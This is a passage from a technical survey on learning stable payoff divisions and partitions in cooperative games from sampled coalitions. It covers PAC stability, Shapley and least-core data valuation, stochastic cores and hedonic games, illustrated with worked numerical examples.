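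This bound also depends on the square of the spread, which is the ratio of the highest coalition cost to the lowest. With a spread of only 2, a permitted excess of about 10%, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 16 million samples for 20 players, which is more than the number of coalitions. At these settings, it requires fewer samples than Blumer and colleagues' formula only above about 90,000 players.

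In general, an algorithm cannot use samples to find a division that approximately satisfies every coalition, even when the sampling distribution is uniform. Suppose 100,000 players form ten blocks of 10,000. Each player adds 1 to a coalition's cost, except that the members of one secret block together add at most 5,500. A random coalition contains about 5,000 members of each block and almost never more than 5,500, so the algorithm cannot tell from the samples which block has the limit. The total cost is 95,500, so any division charges some block at least 9,550. If that is the secret block, it pays at least 74% more than its own cost. Balkanski and colleagues prove that, even for monotone submodular costs, which always have a non-empty core, and for any constant c below 2, no algorithm can guarantee that every coalition pays at most c times its own cost.

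### Shapley values from samples

The Shapley value divides v(N) by contribution instead of stability. Each player receives the average amount they add to the players who arrived before them, over all orders of arrival. In the earlier example with three employees and 90 to divide, the Shapley payments are about 36.7, 31.7 and 21.7. Employees 1 and 2 receive 68.3 together but could earn 70 on their own, so this division is outside the core even though the core isn't empty.

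There is no natural way to require that the Shapley value hold for most coalitions, because its defining properties concern players, not coalitions. Balkanski and his co-authors therefore try to approximate the payments themselves. This is possible if D first picks a coalition size uniformly and then picks a random coalition of that size. For each player and each size, one subtracts the average value of coalitions without the player from the average value of coalitions one larger that include the player. Averaging these differences over all sizes gives the Shapley value. (The formula in the paper adds the differences without dividing by n.)

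The uniform distribution over coalitions is less informative, since nearly every large random coalition contains about half of the players. The samples show what a player adds to a group of that size but very little about smaller or larger groups. If the costs are submodular, a player adds more to smaller groups than to larger ones, and the curvature κ limits how much this can vary. When κ = 0.5, for example, the Shapley value lies between 0.75 and 1.5 times the observed average contribution. Multiplying that average by about 1.06 gives an estimate between 0.71 and 1.41 times the true value, which is an approximation ratio of √(1 − κ). Balkanski and his co-authors prove that no algorithm can improve on this ratio under the uniform distribution.

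Without a limit on curvature, the Shapley value can't be approximated from samples within any constant factor, even for coverage functions. Suppose 100 players form two equal halves. A coalition costs 1 if it includes anyone from the first half, plus 99 if it includes anyone from the second. A random coalition almost always has members of both halves, so a learner who predicts a cost of 100 for every coalition is almost always right. But the learner can't tell from the samples which players are in which half, and so can't divide the cost fairly, because each player's Shapley value is 0.02 in the cheap half and 1.98 in the expensive one.

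Balkanski and his co-authors propose an alternative that samples can always estimate. Their data-dependent Shapley value splits the cost of each coalition equally among its members and weights it by how often the coalition occurs:

φᵢ = sum over coalitions S containing i of Pr[S] · C(S)/|S|.

They prove that this is the only rule with four properties resembling the ones that characterize the ordinary Shapley value:

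- The shares add up to the expected cost of a coalition drawn from D.
- Two players who only ever appear together have equal shares.
- A player who never appears has a share of zero.
- If D is a mixture of two distributions, the shares are the same mixture of the shares under each.

The estimate of a player's share is the sum of C(S)/|S| over the sampled coalitions that include the player, divided by the total number of samples. If costs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that 1,338 samples are enough to estimate the shares of 20 players to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

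The drawback of this simple rule is that it ignores which players cause the cost. Suppose that player 1 alone costs 10, players 1 and 2 together also cost 10, and these two coalitions are equally common. Player 2 adds no cost and has an ordinary Shapley value of 0, but under the data-dependent rule player 2 pays 2.5 and player 1 pays 7.5.

### Valuing data and explaining predictions

Machine learning researchers use cooperative games to measure how much each training example or input feature contributes to a model. The examples or features are the players, and v(S) might be the accuracy of a model trained only on S. Most of this work uses the Shapley value. In *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, Yan and Procaccia (2021) argue for the core instead, especially for paying people who supply data, because a group paid less than its data is worth may withdraw.

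In these games, a researcher can compute v(S) for any chosen coalition by training another model, so the only reason to sample is to save computation. The researcher also chooses the sampling distribution D. If D is uniform, a PAC guarantee covers a 1 − ε share of all coalitions.

Because the core may be empty, Yan and Procaccia use the least core, which keeps the total payoff at v(N) and makes the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible. They minimize the largest shortfall over the sampled coalitions only. The resulting value can't exceed the least-core level for all coalitions, so the usual argument shows that few new coalitions have a shortfall above that level. The nucleolus, a common refinement of the least core, also minimizes the second-largest shortfall, then the third, and so on. They prove that even an approximation of the nucleolus that is accurate for most coalitions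 requires a number of samples exponential in n.

*[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core* (Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado, 2023) repeated the experiments on three datasets with 9 to 16 features. It confirmed that the computed divisions satisfied a larger share of all coalitions as the sample grew from 1% to 15% of them.

The evidence that the least core improves data valuation was weaker. With 10,000 sampled coalitions, they ranked 200 synthetic training points and 600 images of dogs and fish, removed the points in order of value, and retrained the model. Removing the points with the highest least-core values reduced accuracy the most, but on the images the lead over a Shapley method was only about 0.5 percentage points, which they consider inconclusive. With 5,000 coalitions, the Shapley method did better. The Shapley method was also about 50% better at detecting mislabelled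 emails. These results don't contradict the sampling theorem, since many divisions can satisfy nearly all coalitions but rank the points differently.

### Replacing the linear program

Solving the linear program becomes slow when there are many players and samples. In *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024) instead correct the payments a little at a time. Their simplest version starts from an equal split and checks coalitions one by one. If a coalition of k members is short by d, it adds d/k to each member's payment, then lowers all players' payments equally so that the total is again v(N). In the majority game, if {2, 3} is checked first, it is short by 1/3. Players 2 and 3 each gain 1/6, then everyone loses 1/9, which leaves payments of about 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39.

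Gemp and his co-authors compared a more elaborate version of the iterative method, which also searches for the smallest possible shortfall, with the sampled linear program on 2,500 random weighted voting games with 100 players. The linear program used between 500 and 16,000 coalitions, and the iterative method ran for the same length of time. They measured the largest shortfall among 50,000 other coalitions. The iterative method did better on average, although the linear program sometimes did better when the quota was close to half of the expected total weight.

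They also compared the least core with the Shapley value for data valuation, using 50,000 evaluations of v for each method. On datasets of Boston house prices and diabetes patients, the examples that the least core ranked highest mattered more to the model than those that the Shapley value ranked highest. The Shapley value did better on Chatbot Arena, a dataset of 33,000 human judgments about which of two language models gave the better answer.

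*A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* also uses random sampling, but to approximate the whole core. It keeps the constraint for every coalition and samples directions in the space of payments. For each direction, it finds the core division that lies furthest that way, which is a corner of the core. The region between these corners approximates the core from inside, so every division in it is stable. In an eight-player game whose core has 1,405 corners, 1,000 random directions found about 543 of them, which enclosed 97% of the core's volume, in about two seconds. The method requires the value of every coalition, so it can't help a manager with incomplete records.

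### Assigning credit to learning agents

In cooperative reinforcement learning, several agents receive a single shared reward and must learn which of their actions helped. If each agent treats the team's result as its own, it may become less likely to repeat a good action because another agent made a mistake at the same time.

*Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats the credit for each joint action as a payoff to divide among the agents. A coalition's value is the expected gain over the team's usual result if its members take the actions they just tried and the other agents follow their current policies. Suppose agent 1's new action would gain 5 on its own, agent 2's would lose 5, and the two together lose 5. If each agent were credited with the team's result, both would get −5. No division of −5 gives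 every coalition at least its value, so some shortfall must be allowed. The smallest that works is 2.5, which gives agent 1 a credit of 2.5 and agent 2 a credit of −7.5, so agent 1 becomes more likely to repeat its action and agent 2 less likely.

Ji and colleagues usually sampled about half of all coalitions and added a penalty for very unequal credits. Their method won more often than two standard methods, MAPPO and HAPPO, on all five maps they tried in the video game StarCraft II, and it did best on four of five simulated robot tasks. In a test with five agents, using more of the 30 possible coalitions generally helped, especially early in training, but using 10 or 15 still gave competitive results.

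They also prove a PAC guarantee like Yan and Procaccia's, but it explains little about these experiments. The general VC formulas require thousands of samples, while with so few agents only 30 coalitions exist. The guarantee also assumes the coalition values are known, but in practice a neural network estimates them during training and may be wrong.

### Coalitions outside the sample

The main objection to PAC stability is that the coalitions most likely to defect may never appear in the sample. A manager's records cover the teams she assigned, but employees considering leaving choose their own partners. The linear program can increase the risk because it allocates no more than the sampled coalitions require. In the first row of the majority example, player 3 receives nothing because no sampled pair includes player 3, which is part of why {2, 3} would profit by defecting.

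Balcan and her co-authors reply that past coalitions are a good guide to which ones will form in future. For example, if no observed coalition has more than two members, a PAC-stable division will probably hold against pairs, and larger groups may not be a realistic threat. They compare this with Roger Myerson's model, in which players are nodes in a network and only connected players can form a coalition. Both approaches limit which coalitions matter, but Myerson assumes the network is known, while PAC stability relies on the coalitions that have actually formed.

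This reply is convincing when the coalitions that form depend on something the payments don't affect, such as distance or who knows whom. It is much weaker when players can look for profitable partners. With 20 players and a uniform D, a division with a loss of 1% still leaves about 10,000 coalitions that would gain by breaking away, and the players need to find only one.

The mismatch can be partly remedied if it has a known limit. Suppose no coalition is more than k times as likely to consider leaving as it is to be drawn from D. Then the probability that a coalition considering leaving would gain from it is at most k times the loss under D. If k = 5, keeping this probability to at most 10% requires a loss of at most 2%, which takes about five times as many samples as a loss of 10%. No such k exists if coalitions that never appear under D may also consider leaving.

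In image classification, a single rare coalition can matter a great deal. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) added a red marker to every dog picture and some of the cat pictures in a training set, so that a classifier would associate the marker with dogs. The marker can then lower the classifier's "cat" score for a complete picture of a cat, even if the classifier still recognizes the cat. They found that the least core often gives such a distracting feature less credit than the Shapley value does, because the Shapley value averages over many incomplete pictures in which the feature may do less harm or even help.

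The least core limits the marker's credit mainly through the coalition of everything in the picture except the marker. This coalition scores higher than the full picture, so its members must receive nearly all of the total credit or more, leaving little or nothing for the marker. If the picture has 20 regions, a uniform draw produces this coalition about once in a million times. Nagarajan and colleagues report a related finding from *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026): sampling coalitions can make harmful features harder to identify even when it still identifies the useful ones well.

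A researcher who can evaluate any coalition could add the 20 coalitions that each leave out one region, which would take 20 more runs of the classifier. A manager can add a constraint for any team whose value she learns in some other way, such as from a competitor's offer to hire it, but she can't observe what a team that has never worked together would earn.

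## Probable stability compared with approximate, expected and fractional stability

Under a PAC-stable division, few of the coalitions drawn from D would gain by leaving, but those few might gain a lot. Some other relaxations of the core limit how much any coalition could gain by leaving, while others require stability only on average when the coalitions' values are random.

### Small objections or few objections

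The ε-core allows every coalition to be slightly underpaid. We write ζ for the permitted shortfall, because ε already stands for the PAC error rate. A division of v(N) is in the ε-core if

x(S) ≥ v(S) − ζ for every coalition S.

One can think of ζ as a fee that any group must pay to leave, such as a legal fee. The least core is the ε-core for the smallest ζ that at least one division satisfies. A linear program finds the least core by treating ζ as another unknown and minimizing it.

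In the majority game, any pair can earn 1, and only 1 is available in total. Approximate stability requires each pair to receive at least 1 − ζ. Adding this condition over the three pairs gives 2 ≥ 3 − 3ζ, so ζ is at least 1/3, and the equal split achieves that minimum. A pair receives whatever the third player doesn't, so its shortfall equals the third player's payment. The table assumes that D is uniform over pairs.

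| Division | Shortfall of {1, 2} | Shortfall of {1, 3} | Shortfall of {2, 3} | Share of pairs that object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 100% |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 67% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |

The three shortfalls always add up to 1, so changing the division only changes how they are distributed among the pairs. The equal split minimizes the largest shortfall, but every pair objects to it. If player 1 receives everything, only players 2 and 3 object as a pair, but they receive nothing when they could earn 1 together. PAC stability bounds the probability of a violation but not its size.

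Which of these divisions is more stable in practice depends on the cost of leaving. If leaving costs 0.4, no pair gains by leaving the equal split, but players 2 and 3 would still leave the division 1, 0, 0. If leaving is free, the equal split is less stable.

One can combine the two criteria by limiting the share of coalitions whose shortfall exceeds ζ. Yan and Procaccia's guarantee for the sampled least core has this form, but it does not limit the shortfall of a rare coalition that the sample misses.

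### When the values are random

So far the game has been fixed, and only the learner's sample of coalitions has been random. In a second line of research, the coalitions' values are random, as when a team's profit depends on next year's demand. Suppose the three players still earn 1 together, but each pair is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, independently of the other pairs.

A division is in the expected core if the payments add up to the expected value of v(N) and every coalition receives at least its own expected value. Each pair has an expected value of 0.6, so the equal split, which pays each pair 2/3, is in the expected core. The division 1, 0, 0 is not, because the pair of players 2 and 3 receives nothing.

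The ranking changes once the players learn the actual values. The probability that at least one pair is worth more than its payment is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, under the equal split and 60% under 1, 0, 0. The expected core therefore suits agreements that players sign in advance and cannot leave later.

Abraham Charnes and Daniel Granot, who began this research in the 1970s, used a criterion closer to PAC stability. According to *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026), Charnes and Granot measured a coalition's dissatisfaction by the probability that its value will exceed its payment. Their "prior nucleolus" minimizes the largest of these probabilities, then the second largest, and so on. In our example it gives everything to one player, because then only one pair, instead of all three, has a 0.6 probability that its value will exceed its payment. Like PAC stability,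 it counts objections regardless of size. But its probabilities concern each coalition's value, not which coalition will form, and it requires knowing the distributions of those values.

### Stability given the players' beliefs

Ieong and Shoham (2008), in *Bayesian Coalitional Games*, let players agree on a contract that specifies everyone's payment in each possible state of the world. They define three versions of the core:

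- The ex ante core applies before anyone has information about the state. If the players are risk-neutral and share the same beliefs, each coalition's expected payment must be at least its expected value, as in the expected core.
- The ex interim core applies when each player has partial information.
- The ex post core requires that no coalition object in any state.

In our example, all three pairs are worth 1 with probability 0.216. No division of 1 then satisfies all three, so the ex post core is empty. Grabisch and Lorenzini consider this version unnatural, because "ex post" usually means the players know the true state, and then only that state's core should matter. They also describe a stricter approach by Helga Habis and P. Jean-Jacques Herings, who assume that players can't make binding agreements in advance. Their "weak sequential core" requires the payments in every state to be in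 that state's core, so it is empty here too.

Players may also disagree about what a coalition is worth. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Coalition Formation under Uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2004) studies agents who are unsure of their potential partners' abilities and learn about them by working together. An outcome is in the Bayesian core if no group has an alternative that every member, given their own beliefs, expects to be better for them.

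Suppose players 1 and 2 each receive 1/3 and consider leaving to start a joint project, whose earnings they would divide in fixed shares. If both believe the project will earn 1 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, equal shares are worth 0.35 to each, so they leave. Now suppose player 1 believes the probability is 0.9 and player 2 believes it is 0.5. Player 1 would need a share above 37% and player 2 a share above 67%. These add up to more than 100%, so they stay, even though their average belief is 0.7.

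Chalkiadakis, Markakis and Boutilier (2007), in *Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, showed that if a game and all its subgames have a non-empty Bayesian core, then some equilibrium of the corresponding bargaining game leads to an outcome in the Bayesian core. *Distributed Cooperation Under Uncertainty in Drone-Based Wireless Networks* (2020) notes that the Bayesian core reduces to the ordinary core when players know each other's abilities.

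### Learning a division in the expected core

When the distributions are unknown, one can estimate each coalition's expected value from repeated observations and add a safety margin. Pantazis, Franci and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally robust stability of payoff allocations in stochastic coalitional games*, consider all distributions within a chosen distance of the observed one and require that each coalition receive at least its highest average value under any of them. With high probability, every division that meets this requirement is in the expected core. However, the margins must hold for all coalitions at once. With 20 players and 95% overall confidence, each coalition's margin may have only about a 5 in 100 million chance of failing, and the method needs observations of more than a million coalitions.

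Tran, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Expected Core of Strictly Convex Stochastic Cooperative Games*, consider a learner who knows the expected value of the full group, v(N). The learner chooses one coalition at a time and sees one random reward between 0 and 1 for each choice. The paper proves that if the expected core has a lower dimension than the set of all divisions of v(N), no algorithm with a finite number of samples can guarantee a division in the expected core with a probability above 80%.

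A two-player game shows why. If each player expects to earn 0.5 alone and the two expect to earn 1 together, the only core division is 0.5 each. If the players instead expected to earn 0.5001 and 0.4999 alone, the only core division would give them exactly those amounts. The difference between two such games can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of random rewards is enough to distinguish every such pair. The difficulty comes from requiring exact stability. In the second game, paying 0.5 each leaves the first player only 0.0001 short, which an ε-core with even a small ζ would allow.

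Tran and colleagues therefore assume strict convexity. In a convex game, a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. In a strictly convex game, the player adds more to the larger coalition by at least a fixed amount ς. This has two benefits:

- The core is not flat, so some divisions remain in it even if the estimates are slightly wrong.
- Its corners are easy to find. If players arrive one at a time and each receives the expected value they add, the result is a corner of the core. Estimating a corner requires observing only n coalitions.

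Suppose that, on average, single players are worth 0, pairs 0.2 and all three players together 1. The order 1, 2, 3 gives the corner (0, 0.2, 0.8). This division pays {1, 2} exactly 0.2, so even a slight underestimate of that pair's value would put it outside the core. The orders 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2 give (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8, 0). The average of the three corners gives each player 1/3, which pays every pair 0.67 and leaves plenty of room for error.

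The Common-Points-Picking algorithm does this for n players:

1. It chooses n orders of arrival.
2. In each round, it observes new rewards for the coalitions that form along each order, and updates its estimates of the n corners.
3. It computes an error margin for the estimates, which shrinks as the rounds continue.
4. It stops when each estimated corner is far enough, relative to the margin, from the plane through the other n − 1.
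5. It returns the average of the estimated corners.

The stopping rule ensures that the average lies between the true corners, wherever they are within the margins. The core contains every point between its corners, so the average is in the core. The method needs at least n corners because the region between fewer corners is flat, and even a tiny error could move that region away from any chosen point.

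For one choice of orders, Tran and colleagues prove that n^15/ς⁴ samples are enough, up to constant and logarithmic factors. This bound is polynomial but very large. Since rewards are at most 1, ς cannot exceed 2/(n(n − 1)). Ten players can form only 1,023 coalitions, but for them ς is at most 1/45, so n^15/ς⁴ is at least 4 × 10^21.

Orders that rotate the players, as in the example, reduce the power of n in the bound from 15 to 5 if the resulting corners are far enough apart. Tran and colleagues observed this in simulations but could not verify it for every strictly convex game. In simulated games with up to ten players, the number of samples grew at about the same rate as this second bound. No matching lower bound is known.

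### The scenario approach

*Probabilistically robust stabilizing allocations in uncertain coalitional games* (Pantazis, Fabiani and colleagues, 2022) applies the scenario approach to games with random coalition values. Control engineers use this method to design systems for conditions they know only from samples. Here, each sample gives the value of every coalition except the full group, whose value is already known. The "scenario core" contains the divisions of that known value that satisfy every coalition in every sample.

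| | PAC stability | Scenario approach |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | one coalition and its value | one state, with the values of all coalitions |
| Source of uncertainty | which coalition considers leaving | what the coalitions are worth |
| Guarantee | a new coalition rarely objects | in a new state, it is rare for any coalition to object |
| Values observed for 20 players and 199 samples | 199 | about 209 million |

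The direct argument for the sampled linear program also works here, with states in place of coalitions. If a fixed linear objective, with a rule for ties, selects one division from the scenario core of K sampled states, the probability that at least one coalition objects in a new state is at most n/(K + 1) on average. With 20 players and 199 states, this is 10%, the same figure as for PAC stability. The scenario guarantee is much stronger because it covers all coalitions at once, but it requires about a million times as much data.

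*Probably approximately correct stability of allocations in uncertain coalitional games* (Pantazis, Fele and colleagues, 2023) criticizes earlier PAC results as conservative because they rely on VC theory. This criticism applies to the method of proof rather than to PAC stability, since the direct argument avoids VC theory in both settings. The paper also extends the scenario approach to players who each have private samples. A coalition must then be satisfied in every state that any of its members has seen, and the players' error rates add up. If 20 players equally divide a 10% limit on the total error rate, each player's rate can be at most 0.5%.

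The 2022 paper also bounds the probability that a new state makes at least one division in the scenario core unstable. The bound depends on how many of the samples shape the scenario core, which was never more than four in a four-player test. At 99.99% confidence, the bound was therefore about 15% with 200 samples and about 2% with 2,000, and the observed frequencies were always lower. With many players, however, the number of samples that shape the core can be as large as the number of coalitions.

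The scenario core may be empty, because each coalition must receive its highest sampled value even if these values occurred in different states. In our example with random pairs, it is empty with probability 97% after five samples. When it is empty, Pantazis, Fabiani and colleagues allow a shortfall in each state and minimize the total shortfall. They count the sampled states in which some coalition still objects and use this count to compute upper and lower bounds on the probability of an objection in a new state.

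In the example, given a large sample, this method would choose the equal split, because the largest shortfall in each state averages 0.31 under that split and 0.6 under the division (1, 0, 0). However, the equal split faces an objection in 94% of states, compared with 60% for (1, 0, 0). The method minimizes the size of objections and measures their frequency only afterwards.

### The fractional core of hedonic games

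In a hedonic game, players split into groups and care only about who is in their own group. There may be no money to divide, so a coalition blocks a partition only if every member prefers the coalition to their assigned group. *ε-fractional Core Stability in Hedonic Games* (Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues, 2023) defines a partition as ε-fractional core-stable if at most an ε share of all possible coalitions block it. The same count can be applied to the majority game, where one of the seven non-empty coalitions blocks the division 1, 0, 0, and three block the equal split.

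When D is uniform, this condition is the same as PAC stability. Fioravanti and colleagues ask how small ε can be even when the core is empty, and whether an algorithm can quickly find a partition that achieves it. The answer depends on D. Some seven-player games in which players care only about group size have an empty core, so every partition has at least one blocking coalition. If D is concentrated on the coalitions of seven such players, no partition can achieve an ε below 1/128, however many other players there are.

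They obtain much smaller values of ε when D is λ-bounded, meaning that no coalition is more than λ times as likely as any other. The uniform distribution is the case λ = 1. If a firm staffs projects only with small teams, D is not λ-bounded for any λ, because large teams have probability zero.

For anonymous games, in which players care only about the size of their group, the algorithm relies on most random coalitions having similar sizes. With 100 players and a uniform D, about 99.8% of coalitions have between 35 and 65 members. There are 31 such sizes, so at least four players share the same favourite among them. The algorithm puts those four in a group of that size. They would refuse to join a coalition of any other size in this range, so a coalition in the range can block the partition only if it excludes all four. A random coalition does so with probability 1/16. Including the 0.2% of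 coalitions outside the range, at most about 6.4% can block. The algorithm needs to learn only the players' preferences over the likely sizes, which takes roughly n²/ε samples for a fixed λ.

Under the general theorem, ε can shrink almost exponentially with the cube root of n, but for λ = 1 the bound is below 1 only with more than about 1,060 players. If preferences over group sizes are single-peaked, the bound is much stronger, at 4λ/2^(n/4). For 100 players and a uniform D, this is about one in eight million, which still allows up to about 10^23 blocking coalitions.

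Fioravanti and colleagues also cover simple fractional games, in which a player's value for a group is the number of friends in it divided by its size. They prove a similar result for the uniform distribution only. A player who likes half of the others gets about 1/2 from a large random coalition but 2/3 from a group made up of the player and two friends, and so will rarely want to leave that group. If nearly everyone likes nearly everyone else, the algorithm instead forms one very large group. The proof relies on at least n^(1/3)/124 of the n players almost always refusing to leave, and this bound is below one until n reaches about 1.9 million.

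A fractional guarantee also allows some players to prefer being alone to being in their group. The exact core rules this out, because a single player counts as a coalition. With 100 players, only 100 of the roughly 10^30 coalitions have one member, so all of them could object with almost no effect on ε. Yet these objections are the easiest to act on, because the player needs no partners. Fioravanti and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm for anonymous games can put players in groups they like less than being alone. They expect that this could be prevented if each player's value for being alone is known, though perhaps with a larger ε.

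## Forming groups when preferences are known only from samples

The fractional core counts blocking coalitions in a hedonic game where the players' preferences are fully known. But a learner with only a sample of those preferences must assign players to groups without knowing how much they like most of the possible groups. Sliwinski and Zick (2017), in *Learning Hedonic Games*, were the first to study this problem with the PAC model.

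### PAC-stable partitions

We write vᵢ(S) for player i's value for a coalition S that includes i, and π(i) for player i's group in a partition π. A coalition S blocks π if vᵢ(S) > vᵢ(π(i)) for every member i of S. The core is the set of partitions that no coalition blocks.

The learner sees coalitions drawn from D, together with each member's value for them. As with payoff divisions, a partition is PAC-stable if the probability that a new coalition from D blocks it is small, in this case less than ε.

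An algorithm stabilizes a class of games if, for every game in the class and every distribution D, with probability at least 1 − δ, it either outputs a PAC-stable partition or correctly reports that the core is empty. It can't report an empty core merely because the sample is inconclusive. The sample size and running time must be polynomial in n, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

### Why a sample of modest size is enough

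The solution dimension of this problem is at most n for any class of games. Jha and Zick prove this by finding a different player for each shattered coalition. Suppose that, in some fixed game, the partitions shatter the coalitions S₁, …, S_m. Then for each Sⱼ there is a partition π that all the other shattered coalitions block and Sⱼ does not. Since Sⱼ doesn't block π, some member i of Sⱼ likes π(i) at least as much as Sⱼ. Every other shattered coalition that includes i does block π, so i strictly prefers it to π(i), and therefore to Sⱼ. So i likes Sⱼ least among the shattered coalitions that include i. Each player can have only one such least-liked coalition, so m is at most n.

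A partition that no sampled coalition blocks is therefore probably PAC-stable. For 20 players, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the general formula gives 11,236 samples, as it did for payoff divisions. But 20 players have about 52 trillion possible partitions, and the finite-class bound for that many hypotheses is only 346 samples.

Finding a partition consistent with the sample is the hard part. In a transferable-utility (TU) game, a manager can always satisfy the sampled coalitions by paying more. A hedonic game has no money, and the groups in the partition may never have appeared in the sample.

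### Why learning the preferences is not enough

Learning the players' values and then computing a partition in the core of the learned game can fail completely, even if the learned values are right for every coalition that D produces. Suppose there are three players, D produces only pairs, and everyone likes being in a pair but hates being in a group of three. The learned game could have the right values for every pair but wrongly give all three players a high value for the group of three. The computation then puts them together, and every pair blocks the result, so the partition has a loss of 1 even though the learned game has an error rate of zero.

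Sliwinski and Zick prove that the approach works if the learned values v* don't overestimate the groups in the proposed partition, that is, if v*ᵢ(π(i)) ≤ vᵢ(π(i)) for every player i. Suppose a new coalition S blocks π in the true game. With probability at least 1 − ε, the learned values of S are correct. In that case, for every member i,

v*ᵢ(S) = vᵢ(S) > vᵢ(π(i)) ≥ v*ᵢ(π(i)).

So S would also block π in the learned game, which is impossible because π is in that game's core. Only coalitions with wrongly learned values can block π, and their total probability is at most ε.

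### Which classes can be learned or stabilized

The table combines the results of Sliwinski and Zick with those of two later papers. *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games* (Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues, 2023) added the bottom responsive, friends-and-enemies and anonymous classes. *Forming Probably Stable Communities with Limited Interactions* (Igarashi, Sliwinski and Zick, 2019) added the last row.

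| Class | How players judge a group | Learnable? | Stabilizable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additively separable | sum of their values for the other members | yes | no |
| Fractional | the same sum divided by the group's size | yes | no |
| W-games | by the member they like least | yes | no |
| B-games | by their favourite member, then by smaller size | yes | if values are informative |
| Top responsive | by their favourite subset of the group | no | if values are informative |
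| Bottom responsive | by the subset they would most like to avoid | no | if the value of being alone is known |
| Friends and enemies | by the numbers of friends and enemies | yes | yes |
| Anonymous | by size | yes | no |
| Tree-shaped interactions | in any way, if the group is connected | no | yes |

Neither property implies the other. Fioravanti and colleagues explain most of the "learnable" column with hedonic coalition nets, which are like marginal contribution nets but give each player a separate list of rules, such as "add 3 if player 2 is present". They too can describe any game if the rules are unlimited, so they are learnable only under restrictions.

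One sufficient restriction is that the learner knows each rule's condition in advance and has to learn only the number attached to it. Each sampled value is then a linear equation in those numbers, and the pseudo-dimension is at most the number of rules. This covers additively separable, fractional and anonymous games. It doesn't cover W-games, because their conditions depend on each player's unknown ranking of the others. For example, a player gives a group the same value as player 4 if the group includes player 4 and nobody they like less.

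For such games, Fioravanti and colleagues use decision lists, which are chains of "if, then, else" tests. Exactly one rule must apply to each coalition, and each test may involve only a fixed number of players. For each value in the sample, the learner labels the coalitions that have that value "yes" and the rest "no", then fits a decision list to the labels using Ronald Rivest's fast 1987 method.

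### Five players in a circle

Additively separable games are easy to learn because each player's values are a linear function of the group's membership. Sliwinski and Zick show that these games can't be stabilized, with an example of five players in a circle. Each player values the next player at 2 and the previous one at 1. The sampling distribution D is uniform over the five pairs of neighbours, so the samples contain no information about how players who aren't neighbours value each other.

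1. Suppose all the unseen values are −4. In any group of three or more, at least two members would rather be alone. Five players can't all be in pairs, so someone is left over. Under {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5}, for instance, player 4 gets 1 from player 3 but could get 2 from player 5, who is alone and would gain 1. So {4, 5} blocks. Some pair of neighbours blocks every other partition too. The core is empty, and no partition has a loss below 1/5.
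2. Suppose instead that all the unseen values are 0. If all five players form one group, each gets 3, which is the most anyone can get. This partition is in the core.
3. The samples are the same in both games. For ε below 1/5, the learner must report an empty core in the first game, and this report would be false in the second. If it proposes one group of five and the first game is the true one, every player gets −5 and all five pairs block.

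W-games fail in a similar way, even when the values are very informative. Suppose each of five players ranks the next player second and the previous player third among the other four, and the exact rank of a group's least-liked member can be determined from the group's value. The samples then show that each player's favourite is one of the two players opposite, but not which one. The partition {1}, {2, 5}, {3, 4} can be in the core if players 2 and 5 are each other's favourites, and {2}, {1, 3}, {4, 5} can be in the core if players 1 and 3 are. Sliwinski and Zick give two games of this kind for which no partition has a loss below 1/5 in both.

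In B-games, the result depends on how numbers encode the preferences. Suppose player 1 prefers {7, 1, 2} to {5, 6, 7, 1}. Player 1 may like player 2 better than anyone in the larger group, or may like player 7 best in both groups and prefer the first because it is smaller. In Sliwinski and Zick's seven-player example, putting everyone in one group is safe in the first case, but {5, 6, 7, 1} may block it in the second. The learner can tell the cases apart if, say, the whole-number part of a value depends only on the favourite member and the fractional part only on size. Sliwinski and Zick call such values informative, and B-games with informative values can be stabilized.

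Fioravanti and colleagues' example for anonymous games has seven players and withholds even less information from the learner. D is uniform over all coalitions except those of five players that include player 6 or player 7. The learner can therefore find out how these two players rank every group size except five. The core contains a partition into groups of two and five if they like size five best, but it is empty if they rank size five just below sizes three and four.

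### An algorithm for games with enemies

In the "enemies aversion" version of friends-and-enemies games, players first want as few enemies in their group as possible, and then as many friends. The algorithm of Fioravanti and colleagues is short:

1. Keep the sampled coalitions in which no member has an enemy.
2. Find the one with the most unassigned members, and make those members a group.
3. Repeat step 2 until none of these coalitions has unassigned members.
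4. Leave any remaining players alone.

Suppose the sampled coalitions among six players are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {3, 4, 5}, {5, 6} and {2, 6}, and player 6 regards player 2 as an enemy. Step 1 removes {2, 6}. The algorithm then forms {1, 2, 3, 4}. Of the other two coalitions, {5, 6} has two unassigned members and {3, 4, 5} has one, so the algorithm forms {5, 6} next.

No sampled coalition blocks the result. If step 1 removed the coalition, some member has an enemy in it but none in their assigned group, so that member wouldn't leave. If step 1 kept a coalition S, all of S was still available the first time any of its members joined a group, so the algorithm chose a group at least as large as S. The member who joined has no enemies in that group and at least as many friends as in S, so they have no reason to prefer S. In the example, player 3 has three friends in {1, 2, 3, 4} and would have only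 two in {3, 4, 5}.

With complete information, the known method for this class repeatedly finds the largest group of mutual friends, and computing a core partition is NP-hard. The sampled version is fast because it compares only the groups in the sample.

Almost the same algorithm works for bottom responsive games, in which players judge a group by the part of it they would most like to avoid. If a player likes a group at least as much as being alone, then no part of it is worse for them than being alone. Among such groups, the player prefers larger ones. Step 1 therefore instead removes the sampled coalitions that some member likes less than being alone, so the learner has to know the value of being alone.

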